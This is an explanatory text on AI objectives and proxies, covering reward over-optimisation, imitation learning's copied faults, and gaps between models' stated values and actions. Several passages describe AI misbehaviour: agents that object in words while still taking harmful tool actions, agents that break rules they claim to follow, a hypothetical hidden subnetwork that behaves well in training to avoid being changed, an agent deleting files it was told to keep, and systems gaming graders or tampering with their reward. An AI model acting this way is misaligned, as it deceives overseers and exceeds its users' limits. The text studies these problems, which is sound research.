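Irrationality explains the first two rows best. Flattery works partly because people like to hear that they are right and partly because they often don't know that they are wrong. Hidden errors come from context that the rater can't see. Better reasoning can't make up for that, so raters need better access to the facts, such as seeing what a program did as well as what it reported.

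Some political hostility would remain because the people it harms are often not the ones who rate it. Even a rational, well-informed user who enjoys an attack on the other side may give a reward that leaves out its effects on everyone else. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, those effects are omitted features.

The experiments on over-optimisation are the clearest evidence that perfect raters wouldn't be enough. The gold model wasn't subject to fatigue or vanity, and it always chose the answer it scored higher. Its scores also defined true quality, so it couldn't make mistakes. True quality still fell after the peak, because the proxy had been trained on a limited number of choices and its scores were less reliable for answers unlike those it was trained on. Developers can reduce this problem by stopping in time, but to know when to stop they need a measure of true quality that they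 haven't already used as the reward.

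## Imitation learning and the copying of human faults

A system that only copies people has no reward to exploit, so it can't get worse by over-optimizing a proxy score. But demonstrations contain people's faults as well as their skills, and the system is only reliable in situations like those the demonstrators faced.

### What imitation maximises

The training data are pairs of a situation s and the action a that a demonstrator took in it. If π(a | s) is the probability that the system gives to this action, training adjusts the system to make the following sum over all pairs as large as possible:

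Σ log π(a | s)

This formula doesn't include the results of an action. Suppose that when secretaries set up meetings with junior staff, 70% propose 10 a.m. and 30% propose 7 a.m. A system that proposes 10 a.m. with probability q gets an average score of 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.7. The system with the best score therefore proposes 7 a.m. 30% of the time, regardless of what the junior staff think of it.

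Imitation also avoids the problem raised by the theorem about irrational people, because an imitator only needs to learn what a person does in each situation and doesn't have to identify which actions were mistakes. This is an advantage if the demonstrators make few mistakes that matter. A robot arm can copy skilled packers without a model of why they put heavy items at the bottom. Imitation also works better if the task is narrow, because a few thousand demonstrations can then cover nearly every situation the robot will encounter.

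### How small errors add up

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed how small copying errors can compound. Suppose a system trained to imitate demonstrators errs with probability ε in the situations they meet, the task has T steps, and the penalty for a bad step is at most 1. Ross and Bagnell proved that the system's total penalty can exceed the demonstrators' by up to about T²ε. One error can take the system into a situation that no demonstrator ever got into, where it has no examples to follow and may go wrong on every remaining step.

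Suppose a system trained to copy a human driver makes a mistake on one step in a thousand. On a drive of 100 steps, it will average 0.1 bad steps if it always recovers at once, but about 4.9 if it never recovers. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure to 0.2 and almost quadruples the second, to about 18.8.

One remedy is to let the system act and then ask the demonstrators what they would have done in the situations it reached. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon showed in 2011 that errors then grow only in proportion to the length of the task, T, provided that the demonstrator could recover quickly from a mistake. The method requires demonstrators who are available throughout training and a place where the system can make mistakes safely.

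The squared growth is also a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that plain copying can achieve growth proportional to T if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and the learner can represent that behaviour exactly. People are rarely that consistent, though a demonstrator doing a narrow task may come close.

### Causal confusion

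A system can also copy the right actions for the wrong reason, which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine call *causal confusion* in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Their example is a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. In the demonstrations, the light is on almost whenever the driver is braking, so a system that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light alone. When the system drives on its own, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian. A system that couldn't see the dashboard would have had to learn when to brake from the road.

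In tests on simple control tasks and Atari video games, a learner that could also see the demonstrator's previous action predicted recorded demonstrations at least as well as one that couldn't, but performed worse when it acted on its own. A developer who checked only how well the system predicted people would therefore have chosen the worse version.

More demonstrations of the same kind don't help much, because the light and the braking occur together in all of them. De Haan and colleagues instead trained a system that could act on different combinations of cues, then found the right combination either by asking the expert about selected situations or by letting the system act and measuring its reward. The second method needs a score for success, which pure imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

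### Faults that many demonstrators share

Even a perfect copy, one that uses the right cues and never drifts, does what its demonstrators do. In the canteen, people preferred fruit but took cake 80% of the time because it was nearer to the queue, so a perfect copy does the same. If developers make the copy always choose the most likely action, as they often do to get more reliable behaviour, it takes cake every time.

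Choosing the most likely action works much like a majority vote among demonstrators, so it removes errors that few of them make. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a model on chess games between weak players, with ratings up to 1000, and it played at a rating of about 1500 when made to choose its most likely moves. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the vote removes most of their blunders, but it keeps a bias that most people share.

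This may be one way a copy becomes more biased than the people it learned from. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* compared a range of models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas and found that the models showed stronger biases than the people did.

The best-known test of copied faults in language models is TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. It has 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. A model trained to predict human text should pick up these misconceptions. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, although they did better on ordinary trivia questions with a similar form. This suggests that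 the larger models were better at copying human text, including its misconceptions. The researchers had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so the score understates how truthful it was in general.

Later models score higher on TruthfulQA, probably because of further training rather than better imitation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before training on human ratings, and much better afterwards. In Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023), the largest model's share of truthful and informative answers rose from about 50% to 64% with further training, while ChatGPT scored 78%. Scores on the multiple-choice version are harder to trust. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could get 79.6% of its answers right without reading the questions. The questions have also been public since 2021, so a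 recent model may have seen the answers in training.

### Language models' stated values and their choices

If language models copy people's false beliefs, they might also copy hypocrisy. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two standard tests from moral psychology. The models first answered a questionnaire about which values matter in deciding whether something is wrong. They then read short stories describing concrete violations and judged how wrong each one was.

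Both models were reasonably consistent within each test compared with people, but the values in their questionnaire answers conflicted with their judgments of the stories. Nunes and colleagues call this conflict hypocrisy.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025), a later study, seems to show a very large gap between the values models state and the actions they choose. It combined 12 countries with 11 topics to make 132 scenarios, such as health in Nigeria or religion in the United States. For each scenario, models said whether they agreed with each of 56 values. In a separate task, they chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement between statements and choices was only 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini, the highest of the models tested.

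These are F1 scores, which here measure how well the two tasks match on the values a model *disagrees* with. Models disagree in only about 20–30% of cases, and Shen and colleagues note that random answers would score about 0.3. Of all 7,392 pairs, between 14% and 19% didn't match. Human annotators judged a sample of the written actions correct 88% of the time, so some mismatches may come from actions that didn't express the intended value.

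The direction of the mismatches also varies:

| Model | Stated agreement, chose the action against the value | Stated disagreement, chose the action for the value | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |

Only the first column of counts could show hypocrisy, and GPT-3.5-turbo had very few cases in it. Even those cases may be reasonable choices. For example, one model endorsed loyalty but then chose to criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them. Many people who value loyalty would do the same, particularly if the alternative were to support the group no matter what it did.

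Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, tested whether models change principles when a general question becomes specific. They used 23 general questions, each with ten paraphrases and several concrete versions. The probability of choosing a given principle differed between the general and concrete versions by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a model favoured a principle 90% of the time in the general versions, a change of this size could reduce that to about 53% in the concrete versions. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on about 84% of the general questions, leaving few stated principles to compare.

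One example resembles the double standards that psychologists find in people. GPT-4.1 answered that employees should be paid according to their contribution. When asked why a colleague who contributes 5% less than others wants equal bonuses, it chose the explanation that he wants more money. When the prompt put the model in that colleague's position, it instead chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure.

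Other examples are less convincing. GPT-4.1 would sacrifice one person to save five but would not have a car swerve into two people to save five, and someone could consistently hold both views. Another general question was whether *people* care more about looks than money in a partner, which isn't about the model's own preference. The average therefore mixes inconsistency with reasonable attention to detail, and Gu and colleagues don't claim that all such shifts are bad.

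Some studies from 2026 go beyond written choices and test AI agents that can use software. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), models made substantive tool calls in 16,822 cases. The benchmark's judge labeled the model as simply complying in 86% of these cases, and as objecting or refusing in words while still taking the harmful action in 8.57%. That last rate was about 50% for Llama 4 Scout but 1% for GPT-4.1. Someone who read only the text could have mistaken these refusals for safe outcomes.

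*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked agents how committed they were to following the rules, then put them under pressure. Every agent claimed a strong commitment in every run, but they broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Although these rates are low, the agents' answers couldn't help an operator predict which runs would involve a violation.

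A model's choices seem to be better evidence of its preferences than its statements are, at least within one kind of task. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated models' preferences from decisions with uncertain outcomes, and found that these estimates described later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

### Whether copying explains the gap

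Copying is a natural explanation for why AI systems say one thing and do another, because human writing contains plenty of people who do the same. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats the gap between what people say and do as a reason to expect one in AI systems. But the gap in AI systems can also have other causes, and some findings don't fit well with the idea that they faithfully copy human hypocrisy.

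A model learns from millions of writers, and may answer a questionnaire like one group of them and judge a story like another. This would produce a conflict like the one Nunes and colleagues found even if every writer were consistent, so the conflict could come from copying people who disagree with each other, without any copying of hypocrisy.

The models in *Lumen-bench* presumably learned from similar human text, so what they copied does not easily explain why their rates differ by a factor of about fifty. The small number of cases for some models can explain only part of this. Differences in later training seem more likely to matter. For example, developers may teach a model to write refusals without equally training what it does with tools.

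*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) proposes a similar explanation. It measured traits derived from the behaviour of language models, not simply borrowed from human psychology, but the models' self-descriptions still barely tracked human ratings of what they wrote. On a trait close to helpfulness, the correlation was 0.53 when other language models did the rating but only 0.18 when people did. The paper suggests that later training teaches models to present themselves coherently as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match.

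*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves are mostly generic. A model's behaviour correlated more strongly with other models' answers about themselves (0.35) than with its own (0.24). Models also gave more flattering answers when a question named them than when it asked about AI agents in general. People who overstate their honesty have some private knowledge of themselves to conceal, but these models showed little sign of having such knowledge.

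Some choices that AI models make may not come from human examples or from anything developers intended. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) let 20 models from ten providers choose tasks and then made them do the tasks they chose. All 20 had similar preferences, and the paper suggests that the training objectives do not easily explain many of them.

Comparing models before and after their later training would help separate the explanations, since a copied gap should exist before that training. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) made a similar comparison. It gave models everyday dilemmas, repeated them with the underlying values named, and counted how often the choice stayed the same. Choices generally became more consistent with later training and with model size, though one Llama 3 model was an exception. So later training can reduce some inconsistencies while perhaps creating others.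 Both explanations are probably partly right, with imitation supplying many ways of talking about morality and later training favouring the ones that sound good to raters.

### Learning preferences directly

Imitation also teaches a system in detail how people behave, and the system could use that knowledge for other purposes. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that this is a reason to teach a system people's preferences first.

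Gorman and Armstrong divide the information a system can have about people into preferences, irrationalities and behaviour. A system with its own goal that has information only about people's preferences has to offer them something in return for their cooperation. If it has information only about their irrationalities, it can get its way only by exploiting them. Information about behaviour makes it more powerful in general, because it can predict how people will react. Behaviour doesn't reveal preferences without normative assumptions, and developers will probably need many attempts to get those assumptions right. A system that learns from behaviour could therefore become powerful before it has the right goal. To avoid this, Gorman and Armstrong would have people supply some of the missing information by labelling certain things as preferences, instead of having the system first learn people's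 biases and then infer their preferences from what they do.

They illustrate this with a simulated site that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day. A video can match a user's preferences, and it can also match the user's weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. If the squared mismatches are D for preferences and E for weaknesses, the chance that the user watches the whole video is

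e^(−D − E)

and the benefit to the user, compared with doing something else, is 10 − 100D. Suppose one video has D = 0.07 and E = 0.70. The user has a 46% chance of finishing it and gains 3. Another has D = 0.12 and E = 0.14, which gives a 77% chance and a loss of 2. A site that wants people to finish videos picks the second.

The simulation had similar results, averaged over 150 users. A system that knew everything about its users and maximised complete viewings got them to finish about 77% of the videos, with an average benefit of about −2.4. One that chose the videos users would like best got them to finish about 46%, with an average benefit of about +3. A system that started out knowing only users' preferences did less harm at first than one that started out knowing only their weaknesses.

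This early difference supports their ordering, but it didn't last. Every system that maximised viewings gradually learned the rest from what users watched, and moved towards the same −2.4. The system that helped its users also knew all their weaknesses. In this simulation, at least, the objective eventually mattered much more than what the system knew, so preference labels help mainly if they become part of the objective. Gorman and Armstrong concede that learning preferences reveals a good deal about behaviour. The labels also have to come from people, who may mislabel their own biases as preferences.

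### The safety of advanced imitators

The opposing view is that a system that only imitated humans, and did so very well, would be comparatively safe. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans extremely badly. Training pushes the system toward being indistinguishable from people, so anyone who predicts extinction needs to explain carefully how training could go so wrong.

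Cohen and Hutter answer six such accounts. In one, the AI researcher David Krueger suggests that "achieve this goal as well as possible" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve it as a human would". A system that settled on the simpler description might then seize resources that no human would. Cohen and Hutter reply that the system has to explain all of its training data, and that even very thorough human work, such as agonising over a paper for hours, is easy to distinguish from taking over the world to make sure the paper is good.

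In another account, a hidden part of the network has its own goal. It behaves well in training to avoid being changed, and waits until people rely on the system. Cohen and Hutter answer that the network must also contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the hidden part can only approve that answer, which adds nothing, so training should gradually replace the hidden part with something more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on how the network is built.

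The main argument is persuasive when a system imitates a person well in ordinary circumstances. It is weaker when the imitation is poor, and Ross and Bagnell's result shows how a copy can get into situations its demonstrators never met. A system in such a situation is more likely to act incompetently than to conquer anything, though incompetence can also be dangerous. Even if each copy is accurate, a million fast copies of one capable person might also achieve things no person ever has.

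Imitation may still not give people what they want. A perfect copy of the secretaries wouldn't threaten humanity, but it would still propose seven o'clock to junior staff three times in ten. A copy of an average driver would speed, and a copy of a skilled fraudster would defraud people. These faults are compatible with Cohen and Hutter's claim, which is about extinction.

### Doing better than the demonstrators

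People often want a system to do more than copy them. An imitator can be faster and cheaper than a person, and it can avoid mistakes that individuals make, as the chess model did. But when people hardly ever take a better action, training a system to imitate them makes it less likely to take that action.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, shows the difference between imitating human players and training to win. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that learned to predict the next move from about 30 million positions in human games, and was right 57% of the time. DeepMind then trained a copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning, and the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a famous move that it estimated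 a human would choose about one time in ten thousand. It found the move because it could also estimate who would win.

Other ways to improve on the demonstrators also need some measure of what is better. Developers can train a model on only the best secretaries, but someone has to decide which ones are best. They can also have the model write many answers and train it on those that pass a test, but this effectively gives a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. In Go, the measure is the result of the game, but for meetings or news it is another proxy with errors that the system can exploit.

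Chatbot training combines the two approaches, because the penalty for drifting keeps the system close to the original model, which is mostly an imitator. Cohen and Hutter, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, warn in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this may not restrain a very capable system. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator's predictions are uncertain, so it gives some probability to many actions that no person would take. The system can then choose one of these that earns a high reward and incur only a small penalty. They proved this for an idealised imitator and found signs of the same problem in a small experiment with a language model, though they consider present systems too weak to show the full effect.

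## Whether systems that understand people close the gap

Maximising clicks can go wrong because a click count contains no model of the person who clicks. Language models, by contrast, have learned from a great deal of writing about broken resolutions, polite lies and office politics. They can usually explain why a 7 a.m. meeting is unkind to junior staff, even though the calendar doesn't include that information. If a system can already tell what people want, perhaps developers could use its judgement as the objective instead of crude proxies.

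### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

Matthew Barnett made a version of this argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), addressed to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had warned for years that human values are too complicated to write down. In a story by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the device that grants the wish throws her out of it. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, illustrated the same problem with the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

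Barnett separates two problems: obtaining an explicit function that rates outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person would, and making an AI system care about maximising that function. He thinks GPT-4 came close to solving the first, because people could describe an outcome to it and usually get a sensible verdict. He considers this more useful than knowledge hidden inside a system that might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 also generally did what people meant rather than what they literally asked, though Barnett does not claim that it cared about human values. Since MIRI's researchers had described both problems as hard, he concludes that they should now expect alignment to be easier than they had thought.

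Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a very intelligent system to have trouble predicting what people want. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because that detail has to get into the system's preferences, which are much harder to shape than its predictions. Evidence will sooner or later contradict a wrong prediction, but the system may never encounter anything that corrects its aims. A skilled fraudster, for example, understands very well what his victims want but doesn't aim to give it to them.

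One critic remarked that a program could also phone a random person and ask what is good. That single short instruction would give it access to human values, but nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Another participant answered that the person would know little about the decision and think far more slowly than the system, while a language model inside the system could follow every step.

Others asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Vojta Kovarik suggested that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the question is whether powerful systems will do so robustly. They would have to have no conflicting concerns, apply what they learned correctly in new situations, and keep doing so under much heavier optimisation.

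Heavier optimisation is also a problem for the function that Barnett describes. Suppose a system considers a million plans, of which ten are excellent, and a judge recognises all ten but also mistakes one in 10,000 of the others for excellent. The judge will approve about 110 plans, about 100 of them by mistake, so if the system picks an approved plan at random, it will pick a bad one roughly nine times in ten. Reward models are functions of this kind, and in the experiments on over-optimisation, true quality fell once the search had gone far enough. A judge as good as an average person is still a proxy, though a much better one than a click count.

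In a later exchange, Yudkowsky added that any such function needs a physical form. If that form is a person pressing a button, a capable system may discover that drugging the person works as well as pleasing them. Barnett expects supervisors to stay in control, partly because people can use limited AI tools to help them check work and partly because checking work is usually easier than doing it. The second reason is Wei's asymmetry, which holds better for a proof than for an essay or a research report.

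It can also be hard to tell whether a system behaves badly because it lacks understanding. Suppose an AI agent can explain what it means to exceed its authority, but deletes files that its user told it to leave alone. It may have misread its instructions, lost track of them during a long task, or learned in training that finishing the job earns more reward than respecting the limits. Only in the last case would the agent clearly know what its user wants and do something else.

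### How well language models predict people

Language models may also understand people less well than Barnett suggests. Liu et al. (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested this with almost 10,000 choices between gambles, for which they knew how many people had picked each option. A typical question offers $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $7. The second option has an expected value of $3.50, so someone who maximises expected value takes the $5.

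The researchers asked models to reason step by step and predict what a person would choose. This table shows how closely the predictions correlated with the option that had the higher expected value and with what people actually chose. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Who chose or predicted | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
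| People | 0.48 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.62 |

The stronger models predicted that people would be almost perfectly rational. GPT-4o's predictions were much closer to expected value than Llama 3 70B's, but hardly any closer to what people did. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo's predictions were less rational (0.41) but matched people's choices no better (0.58).

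In a second task, the models saw 47 choices that other people had made and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. For example, someone who takes one sweet when they could have had two others presumably likes it a lot. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.95 with those of a theory that assumes rational choosers. They also closely matched people's rankings, because people too expect others to be more rational than they are.

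So these models seem to have learned more about how people interpret each other than about how people behave. Human ratings may not correct this, since raters share the models' expectations. Like most of the gym member's friends, an assistant with this view of people would believe her when she says she will go nine times a month.

The models in that experiment date from 2024. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* (2025) similarly reports that AI systems overestimate how rational and strategically sophisticated people are. Broader tests have used some newer models. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) had 45 models predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, including the same collection of gambles. A perfect prediction scores 100, and assuming that people choose every option equally often scores 0. If 80% of people choose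 the first of two options, a model that predicts 62% scores about 40.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models did better, but reasoning before answering did not help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 with it. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant improved predictions where most people agree but made them worse where people disagree, which is a drawback for a system meant to serve people whose wishes differ from the majority's.

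Other results are more encouraging. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), a framework correctly predicted the outcomes of 78% of 276 economic field experiments, though it was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents in Social Science Research* (2025) describes work in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of experimental effects, often more reliably than human experts. A model can still misjudge the size of an effect, for example by correctly predicting that a reminder will make people exercise more but not how many of them will go.

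Suitable training data also helps. Armstrong once argued that developers would have to build an understanding of other minds into AI systems deliberately, because people use theirs without being able to explain it. A reader pointed out that people can't explain how they recognise cats in pictures either, yet networks learned to do it from examples. Armstrong conceded that such methods might also work for understanding people if the networks had the right data, but said this would not settle what people want when they have no definite preference. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, have since trained a model on 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants. On studies excluded from its training, its predictions were 26% closer to the human answers than the original model's.

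Even a correct prediction can rest on the wrong reasons. According to one theory, people who see a purchase as a treat pay more attention to quality, while people who see it as routine pay more attention to price. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4, choices between standard and premium products, with hints that suggested one view or the other. Every model chose the premium product more often after a hint that it was a treat, as people do. But in the ten models where the researchers could measure attention to price and quality, both shifted as the theory predicts in only 26% of the combinations of model and hint. The experiment compared the models' own choices with a theory of human choice, so it doesn't directly show how well models predict people.

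*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that models often fit theories of rational decision-making better than people do, and *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found this in experiments on business decisions. This is not a fault in itself, because a good assistant should understand human biases without sharing them. It becomes a problem when the assistant assumes that the person it is helping has no biases.

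Models also seem to take official reasons too seriously. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) compared the reasons people gave for liking or disliking a product idea with reasons that language models made up for them. The models repeated the product's selling points even where the real respondent rejected them. For example, one person doubted that plant-based ingredients would give enough protection, but a simulated person may count them as an advantage because the product description presents them as one. A system that does this would probably also be too ready to believe people's public statements about themselves.

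### Armstrong's two scenarios

A system that predicts people perfectly still can't separate their preferences from their mistakes without some normative assumptions. The practical question is how many it needs, and *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic answer.

In the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough for a system to learn what people want. People might tell it that anchoring is a bias, that humans are at least weakly rational, and that they often overlook options they have never seen. These labels contain little information, but they allow the system to use much more. Without them, it could predict what a psychology paper says without treating it as true, as people can with a dishonest politician's speech. The labels let the system use the paper as evidence about people's preferences and mistakes, and then learn the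 rest from other research, encyclopedias and novels.

In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled to separate using a few examples. Someone who pays more for chocolate after thinking of a high number is making a mistake, known as anchoring. Someone who pays more for ice cream on a hot day is not, but the two cases are formally similar. In this respect, anchoring is more like a taste than like racial bias or hindsight bias. The brain also uses the same processes for different purposes, such as when moral feelings about purity draw on disgust.

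A system in this scenario forms a category that fits the labelled examples but mixes preferences with biases everywhere else. When programmers correct it, it handles cases slightly less like those examples, then goes wrong again. Armstrong stresses that greater intelligence would not help, just as it cannot make up for wrong labels when a system learns to classify pictures.

He argues that extra reading may not help either. His example is a quotation attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than war as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader would ask whether the quotation is genuine, what its author had lived through and how war has changed since. Answering these questions requires knowing how people's experiences affect what they say they want, which is what the system was trying to learn from such texts.

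Language models have made the optimistic scenario look more likely, at least for everyday life. They interpret the literature on biases roughly as intended, and would probably call Mara weak-willed for taking cake when she is tired. They seem to have picked up the shared assumptions people use to interpret each other. But Liu et al. found that these assumptions include an exaggerated belief in other people's rationality.

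In the pessimistic scenario, problems arise mainly far from familiar cases, where there is much less evidence. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulations of how people change their minds became steadily less accurate as the starting opinions moved away from those of real people. This fits the pattern, but the study tested predictions of beliefs, not the ability to tell preferences from mistakes.

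Sammy Martin, a reader of Armstrong's post, suggested a method that needs fewer assumptions, and Armstrong found it useful. A system could compare what people do with what they approve of, since a difference between the two may reveal a bias. For example, people discount the future more when they act than when they say what they would prefer. The comparison should work for the gym member, who approves of exercise and doesn't do it, but it would mislead a system about the student who tosses a coin and takes the better task anyway, because her approval of fairness may be part of the pretence.

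### Predicting values from other values

Nobody can demonstrate a preference about every possible outcome. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had the chance to show this by running away from one. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either, because a scorpion threatens things the cousin almost certainly cares about, such as health.

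He concludes that human values are less of a jumble than alignment researchers often assume. People want many things because they expect them to lead to other things, so a system can infer unseen values from known ones. In his formula, the value V of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and each impact is the difference that the person expects o to make to the value they get from some other outcome x.

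In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. With some invented numbers, catching flu is worth −100 to her and staying well is worth 0. She believes that her risk is 10% without the vaccination and 4% with it. Vaccination therefore lowers her expected loss from 10 to 4, so its impact is 6. If the injection itself is a nuisance worth −1, getting vaccinated has a total value of 5. If flu disappeared, the impact would be 0 and she would have no reason to get vaccinated.

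An ordinary inverse reinforcement learner might infer from Miriam's behaviour that she finds vaccinations rewarding. It would then keep booking them after flu had disappeared, and it couldn't infer that she would also like other protection from flu. A system that modelled why she wanted the vaccination would avoid both mistakes. This would help with wider context, because developers wouldn't have to list every outcome people care about.

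The method works best for things such as scorpions and catastrophes, which threaten almost everything anyone wants. It helps less when a person's basic values conflict, as in Armstrong's example of the elected leader who turns authoritarian. Someone with conflicting values may have no settled view, but the formula requires a number for each value. The method also assumes that people's values follow sensibly from their beliefs.

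The beliefs may be false. de Font-Reaulx considers a person who wants to smoke only because they think smoking has almost no effect on their health. He leaves open whether an AI system should help them smoke or do what they would want if they knew the facts. Most people would probably say it should at least tell the smoker the truth first, but this is a judgement about how to treat people, which the system can't calculate from the smoker's values.

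### Written principles and rubrics

If a language model understands ordinary language well, developers can describe good behaviour in words and leave the details to the model. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model writes an answer, criticises it using a written principle, and revises it. Developers then train the model on its revised answers. Next, a model uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replace many of the human ratings used to train a reward model.

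Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models is much longer than the early lists of principles. It mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and relies on the model's judgement to apply them. It also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. The approach resembles Armstrong's optimistic scenario because a fairly short text supplies some normative assumptions and the model fills in the rest from its other training data.

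People still decide what goes into the text and how to resolve conflicts between its principles. They also have to judge whether the trained model follows the text, because a model that can explain a principle may not act on it. If another model does the judging, its errors in interpreting the principles become part of the reward. For example, "be honest but kind" gives little guidance on how bluntly to criticise a beginner's novel, and a model that has learned to flatter may treat "kind" as a reason to overpraise it.

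Rubrics are more specific. Each one lists the criteria for a single task and assigns points to each criterion. A language model usually checks an answer against the list, and the share of points the answer earns becomes the reward. Developers can use rubrics to apply reinforcement learning to tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the whole answer but experts can say what it should contain.

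Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user when to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for mentioning common harmless causes. An answer that does the first two earns 80% of the points. A doctor can read this rubric and object to it, whereas a reward model trained on human comparisons would give only a single number, so nobody could easily see what it had rewarded.

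But an answer that mentions every symptom and cause can also earn full marks, even if it is so long that a frightened user misses the advice about the ambulance. If the rubric leaves out clarity, then clarity is one of the omitted features in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Adding a criterion for clarity would help, but the grader then has to judge clarity, and training will favour whatever the grader mistakes for it. The Redwood Research post described a similar failure, in which persuasive write-ups convinced an AI reviewer. Good rubrics also take a lot of human work, as FrontierCode's did.

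A rubric splits one large judgement into many small ones that people can inspect. This should improve the proxy, and it makes the remaining gaps easier to find. Rubrics work best when experts agree on what a good answer contains, so they may help more with medical advice than with choosing what someone reads.

### Systems that stay uncertain about their objective

Another approach is to design the system on the assumption that its stated objective will be incomplete. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed one such method, *inverse reward design*, in 2017. The system treats the reward its developers wrote as evidence of what they want, and interprets it in light of the situations they had in mind when writing it.

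Suppose developers train a delivery robot on grass and dirt, with a reward that is higher for shorter routes and slightly higher for dirt than for grass. The robot later meets lava, which the reward doesn't cover. If it takes the reward literally, it will cross the lava whenever that is quicker. Under inverse reward design, it reasons that the developers would have written the same reward whether they hated lava or didn't mind it, since there was none in training. If it gives a 20% probability to lava being worth −100 to them, and crossing would save time worth 5, the expected value of crossing is 5 − 20 = −15. The robot therefore goes around.

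This approach accounts for some of the wider context without a list of everything people care about. But the robot must recognize that lava is new to it, and it needs a starting estimate of how bad new things may be. A robot that expects the worst of everything unfamiliar would be useless in a city. The approach also assumes that developers wrote a reward that worked well in training, but the study of self-driving cars showed that they often don't.

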